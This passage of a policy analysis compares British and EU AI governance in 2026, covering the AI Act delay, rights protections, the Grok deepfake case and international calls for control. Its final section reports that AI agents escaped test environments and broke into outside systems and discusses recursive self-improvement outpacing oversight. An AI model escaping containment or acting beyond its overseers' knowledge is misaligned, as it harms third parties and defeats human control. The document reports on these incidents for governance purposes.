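However, "could cover" commits neither side to including AI, and the paragraph does not mention AISI or the AI Office. ITPro's *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* reports that the two sides had yet to confirm the partnership's structure. The leaders also wanted to benefit from technology while "safeguarding our regulatory autonomy". That leaves room for joint research and testing but makes the partnership unlikely to lead to a common AI law.

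Britain's recent agreements with Canada and Norway are more specific. Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI security in October 2026, and The St Kitts Nevis Observer reproduced the text. Britain and Norway signed their agreement on 12 November, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*.

| | EU | Canada | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
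| Main promise on AI safety | Launch a partnership that could include it | Renew and expand existing cooperation | Explore closer cooperation between AISI and AI Norway |
| Exchange of information | No details | Regular exchanges on advanced models, new risks and ways to test them | Good practice in security and testing; the abilities and risks of advanced models |
| Coordinated testing | No details | To explore | Other practical cooperation to explore |
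| Staff exchanges | No details | To explore | Not mentioned |
| Sensitive information | No details | Through suitable Five Eyes channels | Not mentioned |

Britain can share sensitive findings with Canada through the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes Australia, New Zealand and the United States. The AI Office cannot use these channels.

These agreements are more detailed than paragraph 54 but not much firmer. The Norwegian statement creates no legal obligations, and Britain and Canada promised only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The planned Digital Partnership could still go further than they do if officials fill in the details.

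The council of Canada's Digital Partnership with the EU first met in Montréal on 8 December 2025, co-chaired by the Canadian AI minister and a Commission vice-president, according to the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025). A British partnership might also start with politicians. To change how AISI and the AI Office work, those politicians would have to ask the technical staff to do something together, such as test a model or agree on when to warn each other about an incident.

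### British-based advisers to the AI Office

The AI Office already gets advice from academics who work in Britain. Verdict reported in August 2026, when the Commission began enforcing the rules, that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, had become the Office's lead scientific adviser. The Office was still trying to fill that post in March 2025.

The Office and national authorities also have a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. Its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the British-based researcher who called a leaked version of the Paris declaration vague. In November 2026 he and the vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, discussed with the AI Board and the Act's Advisory Forum how the three bodies could work together, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

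Abate and Ó hÉigeartaigh can bring knowledge of British research to Brussels and probably make informal contact easier. But they advise the EU as individual experts, so their appointments do not commit the British government to anything or give the AI Office access to AISI's confidential results.

### Access, staff and secrecy

AISI's access to models before release depends on the American government as well as the developers' consent. The Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI had resumed testing models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

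The interruption showed that AISI could lose its access even if the companies wanted to cooperate. Britain had no legal power to challenge the decision. The AI Office can legally demand access to a model, but if Washington imposed another block, an American developer might have to choose between disobeying its own government and breaking EU law.

The AI Office's main weakness is a shortage of staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the Commission's enforcement powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, about a third of the number that the chairs of the EU code had called for. They have to cover several kinds of danger and models from many companies.

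A shortage of testers makes the Office rely more on what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for example by verifying companies' test results and use of computing power.

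Using AISI's results would help the AI Office, but confidentiality makes this difficult. Thurnherr and colleagues note that AISI handles companies' proprietary information, while the AI Office is a regulator. A developer that voluntarily shows AISI a dangerous flaw might be less open if it expected the finding to reach officials who can fine it. AISI could then lose the access that made its help valuable.

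National security is a further obstacle. AISI's tests for biological or chemical weapons could be useful to an attacker, and sharing them with more people increases the risk of theft or leaks. Thurnherr and colleagues therefore recommend keeping some work separate, including pre-deployment tests that involve sensitive security threats.

The AI Office has to protect companies' secrets too. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, the Commission can exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if it has a suitable confidentiality arrangement with them. AISI is not a regulator, so lawyers might disagree about whether it qualifies, and an ordinary cooperation memorandum would not necessarily settle the question.

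### What could each gain from the other?

The AI Office would gain most from AISI's experience. Thurnherr and colleagues think AISI's work on CBRN risks could help both the Office and developers that must show they comply with the AI Act. They suggest that AISI could lead on new testing methods while the Office concentrates on standardising tests and fitting them into regulation. This would avoid some duplication, but only if the methods suited both sides.

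AISI could gain information that companies have no duty to give it, such as the model reports and incident reports that the AI Office receives under the EU code. Even a summary without company names could help AISI see which dangers are growing. For that to work well, the two bodies would need similar definitions of an incident, or a guide to the differences. Otherwise a rise in reported incidents might only mean that one side had counted something the other ignored.

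Thurnherr and colleagues also propose a memorandum on evaluations, regular meetings to interpret results, and joint funding for researchers who would spend time in both offices. Staff exchanges could pass on practical skills that are hard to convey in a report, such as how to tell whether a model failed a task because it lacks the ability or because its tools stopped working. Visiting researchers would still need clear limits on which company files they could open.

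Tests are probably the easiest thing for AISI to share with the AI Office. AISI could give the Office a new method for measuring models' cyber skills without revealing how any company's model had performed. The Office could then use its own legal powers to get access to a model and run the test. AISI would keep its promises to developers, and the Office would need to invent fewer tests. Sharing tests would be much harder for biological weapons, where AISI keeps the tests secret as well as the results.

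## Do Britain and the EU still differ over rights and everyday harms?

Britain and the EU still differ most over the law on ordinary software that employers, banks and public authorities use to make decisions about people. The cooperation between AISI and the AI Office covers advanced models, not this software. The EU has adopted detailed duties for the companies that make the software and the organisations that use it, while Britain relies on general laws against discrimination and the misuse of personal data. In July 2026, however, EU legislators postponed most of these duties until at least December 2027, so a job applicant in Paris currently has little more AI-specific protection than one in London.

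### What the AI Act requires for hiring, credit, policing and benefits

The AI Act defines its high-risk tier mainly by listing uses in an annex. The table shows four of the areas covered and which organisations must assess the effects on people's rights before using a system.

| Area | Examples of high-risk uses | Who must assess the effects on rights? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and work | Filtering applications, evaluating candidates, deciding on promotion or dismissal | Public employers and private providers of public services, but not other private employers |
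| Credit | Judging whether a person is creditworthy, except to detect fraud | All lenders |
| Policing | Assessing the reliability of evidence or the risk that someone will offend | Police forces |
| Benefits | Deciding whether to grant, reduce, stop or reclaim a benefit | Public authorities and private firms acting for them |

Suppliers have most of the duties, but an organisation using a system must have a trained person oversee it and must tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. The Act also bans using AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on a personality profile.

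The fundamental rights impact assessment, required by Article 27, is the clearest expression of the EU's framing. Suppose a city council wants software to flag housing benefit claims for investigation. Before using it, the council would have to describe:

- where in its procedures it will use the software;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people it is likely to affect;
- the specific harms they could suffer, such as losing a payment to which they are entitled;
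- how staff will oversee the software;
- what the council will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

The council must update the assessment if any of this changes, and send the results to the authority that supervises the market. In November 2026, according to Uuk, the Commission published a draft template, written by the AI Office with help from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, and invited comments until 15 January 2027. Organisations will have to use the final version.

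The council has to notify the authority of its assessment but does not need approval, and Article 27 does not set a level of risk at which the council must abandon the software. Article 27 also does not cover most private employers, so a firm that shortlists candidates with biased software would not have to write an assessment. Its applicants would depend on the supplier's checks and the firm's own supervision of the software.

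### Why did the EU delay these duties?

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed changing the timetable as part of the AI Omnibus. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states failed to reach a deal on 29 April 2026 but reached one on 7 May, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

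The EU has delayed its rules for the sensitive areas, including employment, education, credit and law enforcement, by 16 months to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. It also moved the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights to that date. The rules for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028.

According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the Omnibus aims to simplify the AI Act, reduce the burden on companies and address acknowledged problems in implementing it. The first two aims concern competitiveness, and the third concerns readiness.

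The readiness argument is convincing. European standards bodies were late with the technical standards on matters such as how companies should check training data. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still in draft when legislators published the Omnibus, according to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. A small supplier could therefore have faced fines while still unsure whether the rules covered its product.

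But readiness explains only part of the Omnibus. Legislators also exempted AI in machinery from meeting both the AI Act and separate machinery rules, after lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, according to AI Law Wiki. More time would have solved a shortage of standards, whereas the exemption is a lasting concession to an industry very important to Germany.

Critics saw the delay as a retreat. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act's August 2026 Compliance Split*, an unsigned web article from before the deal, reports that the EU's data protection authorities warned of a regulatory backslide and that civil society groups feared weaker protection of fundamental rights. This account is second-hand, but the concern has a solid legal basis. Article 111 of the Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems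 that public authorities use have a separate deadline. The delay therefore probably lets more private hiring and credit software escape the rules for years and leaves people without protection in the meantime.

Other parts of the Omnibus strengthen protection. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that legislators added prohibitions on sexual imagery and gave companies a broader legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. To find out whether software marks down applicants from an ethnic minority, a supplier usually needs to know which applicants belong to it, and data protection law restricts the use of that information. The change helps prevent discrimination but somewhat weakens privacy.

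### How does Britain deal with the same harms?

Narayan said in evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that data protection law, the Human Rights Act and equality law applied to AI as they did to any other technology. Public authorities also have a duty to consider how their decisions affect equality.

Under the Equality Act, a rejected applicant can sue an employer whose software puts women at a disadvantage, even if nobody intended it, and the employer then has to justify using the software. Data protection law requires an organisation to assess in advance any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. A British council that wanted to flag benefit claims with AI would probably have to write such an assessment, and much of it would resemble the one Article 27 requires.

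British law has also become more permissive about automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make important decisions about people entirely by computer in more cases. Organisations must still tell the people affected, and let them challenge the decision and have a human review it.

Britain and the EU differ mainly in when regulators can step in, and against whom. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 British regulators have responsibilities for AI, and none is dedicated to it. Ofcom, the data protection authority and the equality commission cannot approve or refuse an AI product before it goes on sale. Ofcom told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that its powers over AI apply when somebody deploys a system for a particular use.

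That can still be early enough. When Meta launched its AI agent Muse in Britain, the competition authority warned businesses that consumer law applied in full. Meta amended its terms to make them fairer to British consumers, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. But bias in hiring software is harder to catch early than unfair terms of service, which a regulator can read on the day they appear. The bias shows up only across many decisions, and rejected applicants see only their own.

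### What did the Joint Committee on Human Rights recommend?

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, opened an inquiry in July 2025 into whether existing law was enough. On 14 September 2026 it concluded that the law was not enough. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the law "patchy and confused" and argues that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to their customers. It describes AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, flags workers for discipline without good reason and scans faces in public without consent.

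They focused on equality, privacy and the right to an effective remedy. Not every regulator thought new law was necessary. The data protection authority told the committee that the problems in its field were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee made 20 recommendations. The committee wanted an AI bill that graded systems by risk, as the EU's law does. The table compares its main proposals with the nearest EU rules.

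| Committee's proposal | Nearest EU rule | How they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Ban uses such as subliminal techniques, inferring emotions and the misuse of profiling or biometric data | Prohibited practices in the AI Act | Similar, with details left to a public consultation |
| Ban the development of very powerful AI that may be able to evade human control | None | Stricter than the EU |
| Require approval before anyone supplies or uses a system that poses a high risk to human rights | Most suppliers in the sensitive areas check their own systems | Stricter than the EU |
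| Require developers, suppliers and users to prevent unacceptable risks | Separate duties for suppliers and users | Similar |
| Create a single AI regulator that can order remedies for individuals | The AI Office and national authorities share enforcement | More centralised than the EU |
| Make developers submit powerful new models to AISI for testing | Developers report to the AI Office, which can demand access | Stricter, because testing would be routine |

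The committee also said that having a "human in the loop" was not enough on its own to make an automated decision fair, according to Mondaq. An official who approves 300 computer recommendations a day may never have time to question one. Members wanted people to receive enough information to challenge automated decisions effectively.

A bill on these lines would bring British law much closer to the EU's and in places go beyond it. But Alex Sobel, the Labour chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, said in the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that no country had an approach to AI that was "fit for purpose", so he was not treating the AI Act as a model to copy.

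The government missed its 14 November deadline to reply. Three days later, campaigners and academics complained to Burnham about his government's "continued failure to deliver human rights-based AI regulation" (Open Rights Group, *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation*, 2026). Ministers replied by the end of the month. According to the Society for Computers & Law, they said they would keep the existing framework under review but did not commit to an AI bill, a new oversight body or legal powers for AISI.

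The committee's report is therefore good evidence that some British parliamentarians have adopted a framing close to the EU's, but not that the government has. In ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, Sophie Sheldon, a lawyer at Simmons & Simmons, said that pressure for a single law was growing. Ministers have so far resisted that pressure.

### Grok and sexualised images

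In early 2026, British and EU regulators faced the same harm from the same product. Grok is xAI's chatbot, built into Elon Musk's social network, X. Users had it turn photographs of real people, mostly women, into sexualised images, which then spread on X. Some of the images appeared to show children.

Both sides reacted within weeks, and neither used an AI law. Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Commission opened one the same month under the Digital Services Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

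The two laws impose similar duties. The EU law requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including illegal content and violence against women. The British law requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take steps to keep users from seeing it, and remove it quickly. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, or £18 million if that is higher, while the Commission's limit is 6 percent of worldwide turnover. On this harm, at least, companies have no obvious reason to see Britain as the more lenient regulator.

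Both laws were designed mainly for content that people share or search for. If a chatbot makes an abusive image for one user who never posts it, platform law may not apply, even though the victim's likeness has been misused. British and EU legislators have dealt with this gap in different ways.

Britain has relied heavily on criminal law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. In January 2026 ministers promised to make it a crime to supply tools designed for this purpose. An offence limited to such tools might not cover Grok, which can do many other things.

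Platforms also have new duties. After Parliament passed the Crime and Policing Act 2026, Ofcom proposed that services remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report, according to the Society for Computers & Law. Ofcom also expects certain services to use hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known illegal images, and is investigating two companies it suspects of not doing this. Hash matching helps to stop known images from spreading again, but it cannot detect newly generated ones, such as those made by Grok.

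The EU used the Omnibus to add a ban to the AI Act. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown, according to Help Net Security. A 2024 EU directive had already given member states until June 2027 to criminalise sharing such deepfakes.

This is probably the clearest case of convergence on an everyday harm. In July 2024 neither side had a specific ban on creating these images with AI, and by December 2026 both did. Britain's ban applies mainly to the person who makes the image, while the EU's applies to the AI system. Britain started earlier, with a promise in Labour's 2024 manifesto. The Commission's Omnibus proposal of November 2025 did not include a ban, and legislators added one after the Grok images appeared. The shock over those images, which both sides shared,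 explains that timing better than British influence does.

### A rights treaty that Britain has not ratified

Britain and the EU both signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law on 5 September 2024, two months after Labour took office. The convention was the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe is a 46-member human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and still includes Britain.

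Countries that ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention must make sure public authorities' use of AI respects human rights. They have to assess risks, keep records that people can use to contest decisions, and provide effective remedies. The duties are broad, and governments have much freedom in how they apply them to private companies. Governments can also exempt activities that protect national security, and this exemption covers much of what concerns AISI.

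Britain had signed but not ratified the convention by September 2026, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a timetable, according to Mondaq. ECNL's *Innovation thrives when rights come first* (2025) had already urged ministers to ratify it quickly. Signing signalled agreement on principles, and was a stronger step than the Bletchley Declaration because it opened the way to binding duties. But until Britain ratifies the convention, ministers do not have to change anything at home to meet it, so it cannot yet lead to harmonisation.

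### Is the delay a change of framing or only of timetable?

The Omnibus makes Britain and the EU look more alike than they are. In December 2026, as in July 2024, neither applied AI-specific duties to suppliers of ordinary hiring software. If the EU's rules had begun on time in August 2026, the gap between the duties in force would have widened. The 16-month delay prevented this, but it did not bring the two sides closer than they were in July 2024.

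The gap between the laws Britain and the EU have adopted has hardly changed either. Hiring, credit, policing and benefits are still in the EU's high-risk tier, and the Commission is still preparing organisations to assess the effects on fundamental rights. The National Law Review warns companies against reading the Omnibus as a broad pause on regulation.

The EU's reasons for the delay bring it somewhat closer to Britain. EU legislators have now accepted, for their own law, a version of the British white paper's argument about the burden of early, general rules. They have given competitiveness more weight without saying that discrimination matters less. In Entman's terms, the EU defines the problem much as before but is more cautious about the remedy.

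British ministers have not moved towards the EU in return. In October 2025 a witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government's AI opportunities plan made "no mention of human rights", according to the UK Parliament. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the four international guardrails Burnham called for at the end of November 2026 concerned human control, openness about risks, independent checks and keeping AI a force for good. None mentioned discrimination or privacy.

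The delay mostly changes the timetable. A second postponement in 2027 would make that view harder to defend, especially once the standards are ready, and removing hiring or credit from the high-risk list would move the EU towards the British position.

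## How did the AI incidents of 2026 change what each side says and does?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped closed test environments and broken into outside organisations' systems. Meta reported a similar case. Governments that had mostly discussed loss of control as a future danger now had real incidents to respond to.

The EU responded mainly with its new legal powers. The AI Office questioned developers, and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen endorsed an international call for mandatory testing of frontier models. Britain did not endorse the call. By the end of November, however, Andy Burnham had made human control of AI the main aim of Britain's coming G20 presidency, though he still had no new legal power over the companies that build the models.

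### The AI Office's first questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, the month its enforcement powers began. Accounts differ on the date and on whether companies had to reply. Mondaq gives 29 August and calls the requests legally binding. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August and reports that they were titled "Simple request for information".

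Mätzler's date is probably right, because he is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers and so is closer to the events. Another reason is that 29 August was a Saturday.

Mondaq is probably right on the legal question. It explains that, for some finished AI systems that the AI Office supervises, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it gives a false or misleading answer. But the August requests concerned models, which fall under Article 91 of the AI Act, and the Commission can fine a model provider that ignores an Article 91 request. "Simple" therefore probably means only that officials sent the request without first adopting a formal decision.

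The AI Office asked leading developers how they secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. It sent a second set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the Office. Copyright holders need those summaries to find out whether a company has used their work. The Office was therefore enforcing the copyright and transparency rules at the same time as those on systemic risk.

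According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. But Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told Portuguese journalists on 9 November that the August requests were general questions to all the main companies, and that all had replied. The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents only on 6 November, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. That was more than three months after the first disclosures.

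The Commission wanted to know:

- how many incidents there had been, and which had affected Europe;
- which models had caused them;
- how the companies had changed their practices afterwards;
- whether new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor, a question that Uuk reports.

Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the AI Act requires, but the Commission still lacked a complete picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

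A serious weakness in the EU's system is that reporting deadlines under the code of practice start only when a company learns of its model's involvement in an incident. A company that doesn't notice what its agents have done therefore faces no deadline. Heavier fines for late reports would do little to fix this, but better monitoring inside companies would help.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. One possible difficulty is that the Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. A developer could argue that an agent running on an unreleased model is exempt, even if it damaged someone else's systems.

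Virkkunen told the journalists that requests for information always come first and that the Commission could go on to open investigations. The civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament behind the open letter on verifying developers' claims asked EU leaders to make sure the Commission followed up its requests with the Act's full range of measures, from evaluating models itself to fines and removal from the market.

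### What did the Call for Control ask for?

The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly in New York. The signatories wrote that frontier AI "poses serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. They cited the recent incidents, as well as warnings from scientists and technology executives.

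They made three sets of demands:

- **Companies** should adopt transparent safety protocols, accept mandatory testing before deployment, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- **Governments** should coordinate their standards, share methods for reporting serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
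- **UN member states** should build on existing international arrangements and explore creating an institution to set standards and enable verification. It would also bring governments together when AI systems pass certain capability thresholds.

The Call for Control is not binding. As Hindustan Times points out, the signatories did not specify the thresholds or create a UN agency. Signing it also could not make testing mandatory, since each government would have to pass its own law or agree to a treaty.

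Von der Leyen signed for the EU. This committed her to little new, because the AI Act already requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. But the proposed international institution went further than EU law.

The first list of signatories included the EU and 20 countries, among them Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Eight of the 20 were EU members, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, whereas all 27 had supported the Paris declaration of 2025. Von der Leyen's signature is therefore good evidence of the Commission's position but weaker evidence of the member states'. Britain, France, the United States and China were not on the first list, though the statement remained open to others.

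None of the three sets of demands concerns discrimination or privacy. The dangers covered in the Call for Control are much closer to those in the British framing of 2023 than to those addressed by the AI Act's rules on hiring and credit. The declaration that the EU signed in Paris in February 2025 did not mention loss of control, but nineteen months later the Commission president endorsed a statement devoted to it.

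The Commission also used the language of the Call for Control afterwards to describe what the EU's law on frontier models was for. When Virkkunen announced in Dublin in October that the AI Office had begun enforcing its rules, she repeated the statement's words that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

### Should Britain have signed?

Burnham spoke at the General Assembly on 22 September, the day after the launch. He said Britain wanted to be an "honest broker" and help agree "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to do this and draw on other countries' initiatives, including the one Norway had just proposed. He called such initiatives "welcome" but had not signed Norway's.

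He argued that Britain had a close relationship with the United States, growing ties with the EU and a working dialogue with China. The most capable models come from American and Chinese companies, so a global agreement without those two governments would leave out most of them. A country may find it easier to bring both governments into an agreement if it has not already joined a group asking for more than they will accept.

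Burnham also spoke of finding a "sweet spot" between being a "doom monger" and embracing AI with no further guardrails. He said he wanted to assure Donald Trump that Britain would take this approach, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*.

Darren Jones, a former Labour Cabinet minister, thought Britain could sign the proposal and still act as a broker. He called the signatories Britain's "natural allies" and encouraged the government to join them, then offer to negotiate with Washington over how to apply the proposal. He argued that Britain and the United States already led the world in pre-deployment testing, although it was voluntary. He believed they could agree on mandatory tests that did not harm competition between companies or countries or create too much new paperwork.

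Jones also explained why ministers might hesitate. He said Britain had special access to American models through AISI, which was part of the reason it would want to stay "in lock step" with the United States.

The first list of signatories supports Jones's argument. Canada and Australia signed, although both share intelligence with the United States through the Five Eyes alliance. A close ally could evidently endorse the Call for Control without abandoning its relationship with Washington. But neither country had as much access to unreleased American models as Britain did, so they risked less by signing.

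Trump's speech to the General Assembly, a few hours before Burnham's, supports the case for caution. He said that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for advanced AI. Norway and Finland had asked countries only to explore a new institution, but Trump would probably have treated a British signature as support for such a scheme.

As a broker in the G20, which usually works by consensus, Britain will need the agreement of the United States, China and the other members. If it puts off its own commitments until they all agree, it could wait a long time.

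### A better test than Paris

Britain may have refused to sign in Paris because it wanted a firmer text on security or because it was following the United States. The Call for Control helps to separate these explanations, because it contains much more on security and the United States did not sign it. If Britain had mainly wanted firmer security commitments, it would probably have signed in New York. It did not, which supports the view that it was following the United States.

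Britain could, however, agree about the danger but reject the proposed response. Burnham told the General Assembly that governments had to heed industry insiders' warnings of an existential risk to humanity. He could still have objected to mandatory testing, since AISI relies on companies' cooperation, or preferred the G20 to a new UN institution.

The objection to mandatory testing is weaker than it first appears. By the time of Burnham's speech, British officials had told AI firms that they expected full visibility of new models and had threatened to legislate for transparency. The government therefore did not object to compulsion in principle, though a duty to be transparent is milder than a duty to submit to tests. The objection to a UN institution is also weak, because signatories agreed only to explore one.

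These objections are also hard to separate from the wish to stay close to Washington. Trump opposed international controls on AI, and his administration had shown that it could cut off AISI's access to American models. British ministers therefore had a practical reason to object to any remedy he disliked.

Burnham called for global standards on the same day that Trump rejected global control, so Britain was not simply repeating the American position. The evidence fits a narrower explanation, that Britain says what it thinks about the danger but avoids signing proposals for control that the United States opposes. Two refusals are a small sample, and they came under different prime ministers, but together they make American influence more likely than it seemed after Paris alone.

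### Macron's meeting and the EU's new push

On 9 November Emmanuel Macron, the French president, brought together about 50 government leaders, company heads and researchers in Paris and by video. He said AI posed real risks to "collective security", according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures*. The participants agreed on three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. France's emphasis had changed greatly since it hosted the 2025 summit.

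Seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed a common text at the November meeting. They promised to disclose known risks and to plan ways to interrupt their models. Their evaluations are meant to cover malicious use and loss of control. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI*.

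Burnham took part remotely and offered AISI's expertise, which shows that Britain was willing to join a French-led effort on the same dangers when companies were making voluntary promises. This is weaker evidence about British policy than a signature would be, because attending a meeting commits a government to very little.

Meanwhile, the Commission was trying again for a global pact. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. EU officials hoped that a weakened Trump would be easier to persuade, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Von der Leyen said that working with Congress would create an opportunity to discuss global governance, but that it would take time. Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

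EU ministers joined calls for a global AI safety pact in Brussels on 1 December, after new warnings from Anthropic. Hungary's technology minister wanted the EU to take a common position and start work on an international agreement. His government had already proposed placing external evaluators inside the laboratories that develop advanced models, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

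The ministers stressed different concerns. Estonia's minister also worried about AI-enabled propaganda and autonomous weapons. Germany's minister said that Europe needed to catch up with the leading developers, a concern about competitiveness that would have fitted equally well in a British speech.

Britain and the EU are therefore both seeking a global agreement and plan to use the G20, where the EU has its own seat. Britain is relying mainly on its G20 presidency, while the EU is also working through the UN and the G7.

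### Narayan's promise to legislate "wherever necessary"

British ministers began to talk more firmly about legislating on AI in October. In August Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had said the government would look at regulation if circumstances changed. On 12 October he said, "We will legislate wherever necessary," according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. He thought it likely, "if not inevitable", that Britain would suffer a major cyberattack like a recent one on Australian healthcare.

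Narayan also argued more broadly that Britain depends on technology that foreign companies develop, and that if the state cannot control that technology, neither can the voters it represents. He called this a question of national security and of "democratic power". The AI Act also protects democracy, but Narayan was mainly worried about the state losing control to foreign developers. The Act's rules on hiring and benefits, by contrast, protect individuals from the organisations that use AI on them, including the state.

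Narayan told developers to listen to their scientists' warnings, investigate unexpected behaviour and not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. The last point closely resembles the EU code's rule that a company must not proceed while a model's risks are unacceptable, but companies in Britain could legally ignore Narayan's appeal.

The government also planned to use frontier AI for defence. Two pilot schemes had already helped find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems. The government would consider stronger legal protections and ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, partly through a cyber security bill before the House of Lords.

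Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on AI developers. She said that even the incident-reporting plan was only under consideration, and that it might apply to the operators of essential services that suffer an attack, not to the companies whose AI carried it out.

An invented case illustrates her objection. An AI agent breaks into a hospital's computer system. If only the hospital has to report the attack, officials learn that it happened, but perhaps not which model was responsible or whether that model had attacked anyone else. The EU code requires the model's developer to report, and the developer is better placed to answer both questions if it has noticed the attack.

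### AISI's letter

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AI was approaching a "tipping point". He based this partly on a letter from AISI's directors, which his office published the same day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

AISI was concerned with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. Companies already use their models to help create the next generation, and if the new models are better at this work, people may do less of it each round. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

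If AI becomes more capable faster than people learn to supervise it, safeguards that work for one generation of systems may fail for the next. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for much more capable systems. They also warned that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. Since governments may not get a clear warning, they have reason to agree on safeguards in advance.

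AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete by itself had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it was doubling in under five months, and the strongest models released since then had improved even faster, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

Growth over a year depends strongly on the doubling time:

growth in 12 months = 2^(12 / doubling time in months)

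The length of the tasks grows about 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and about 5.3-fold if it doubles every five.

These figures are good evidence that models are rapidly getting better at cyberattacks. They are weaker evidence of recursive self-improvement, because breaking into a computer system and designing a better model require different skills. A model could get much better at hacking and still need human researchers to decide which experiments to run.

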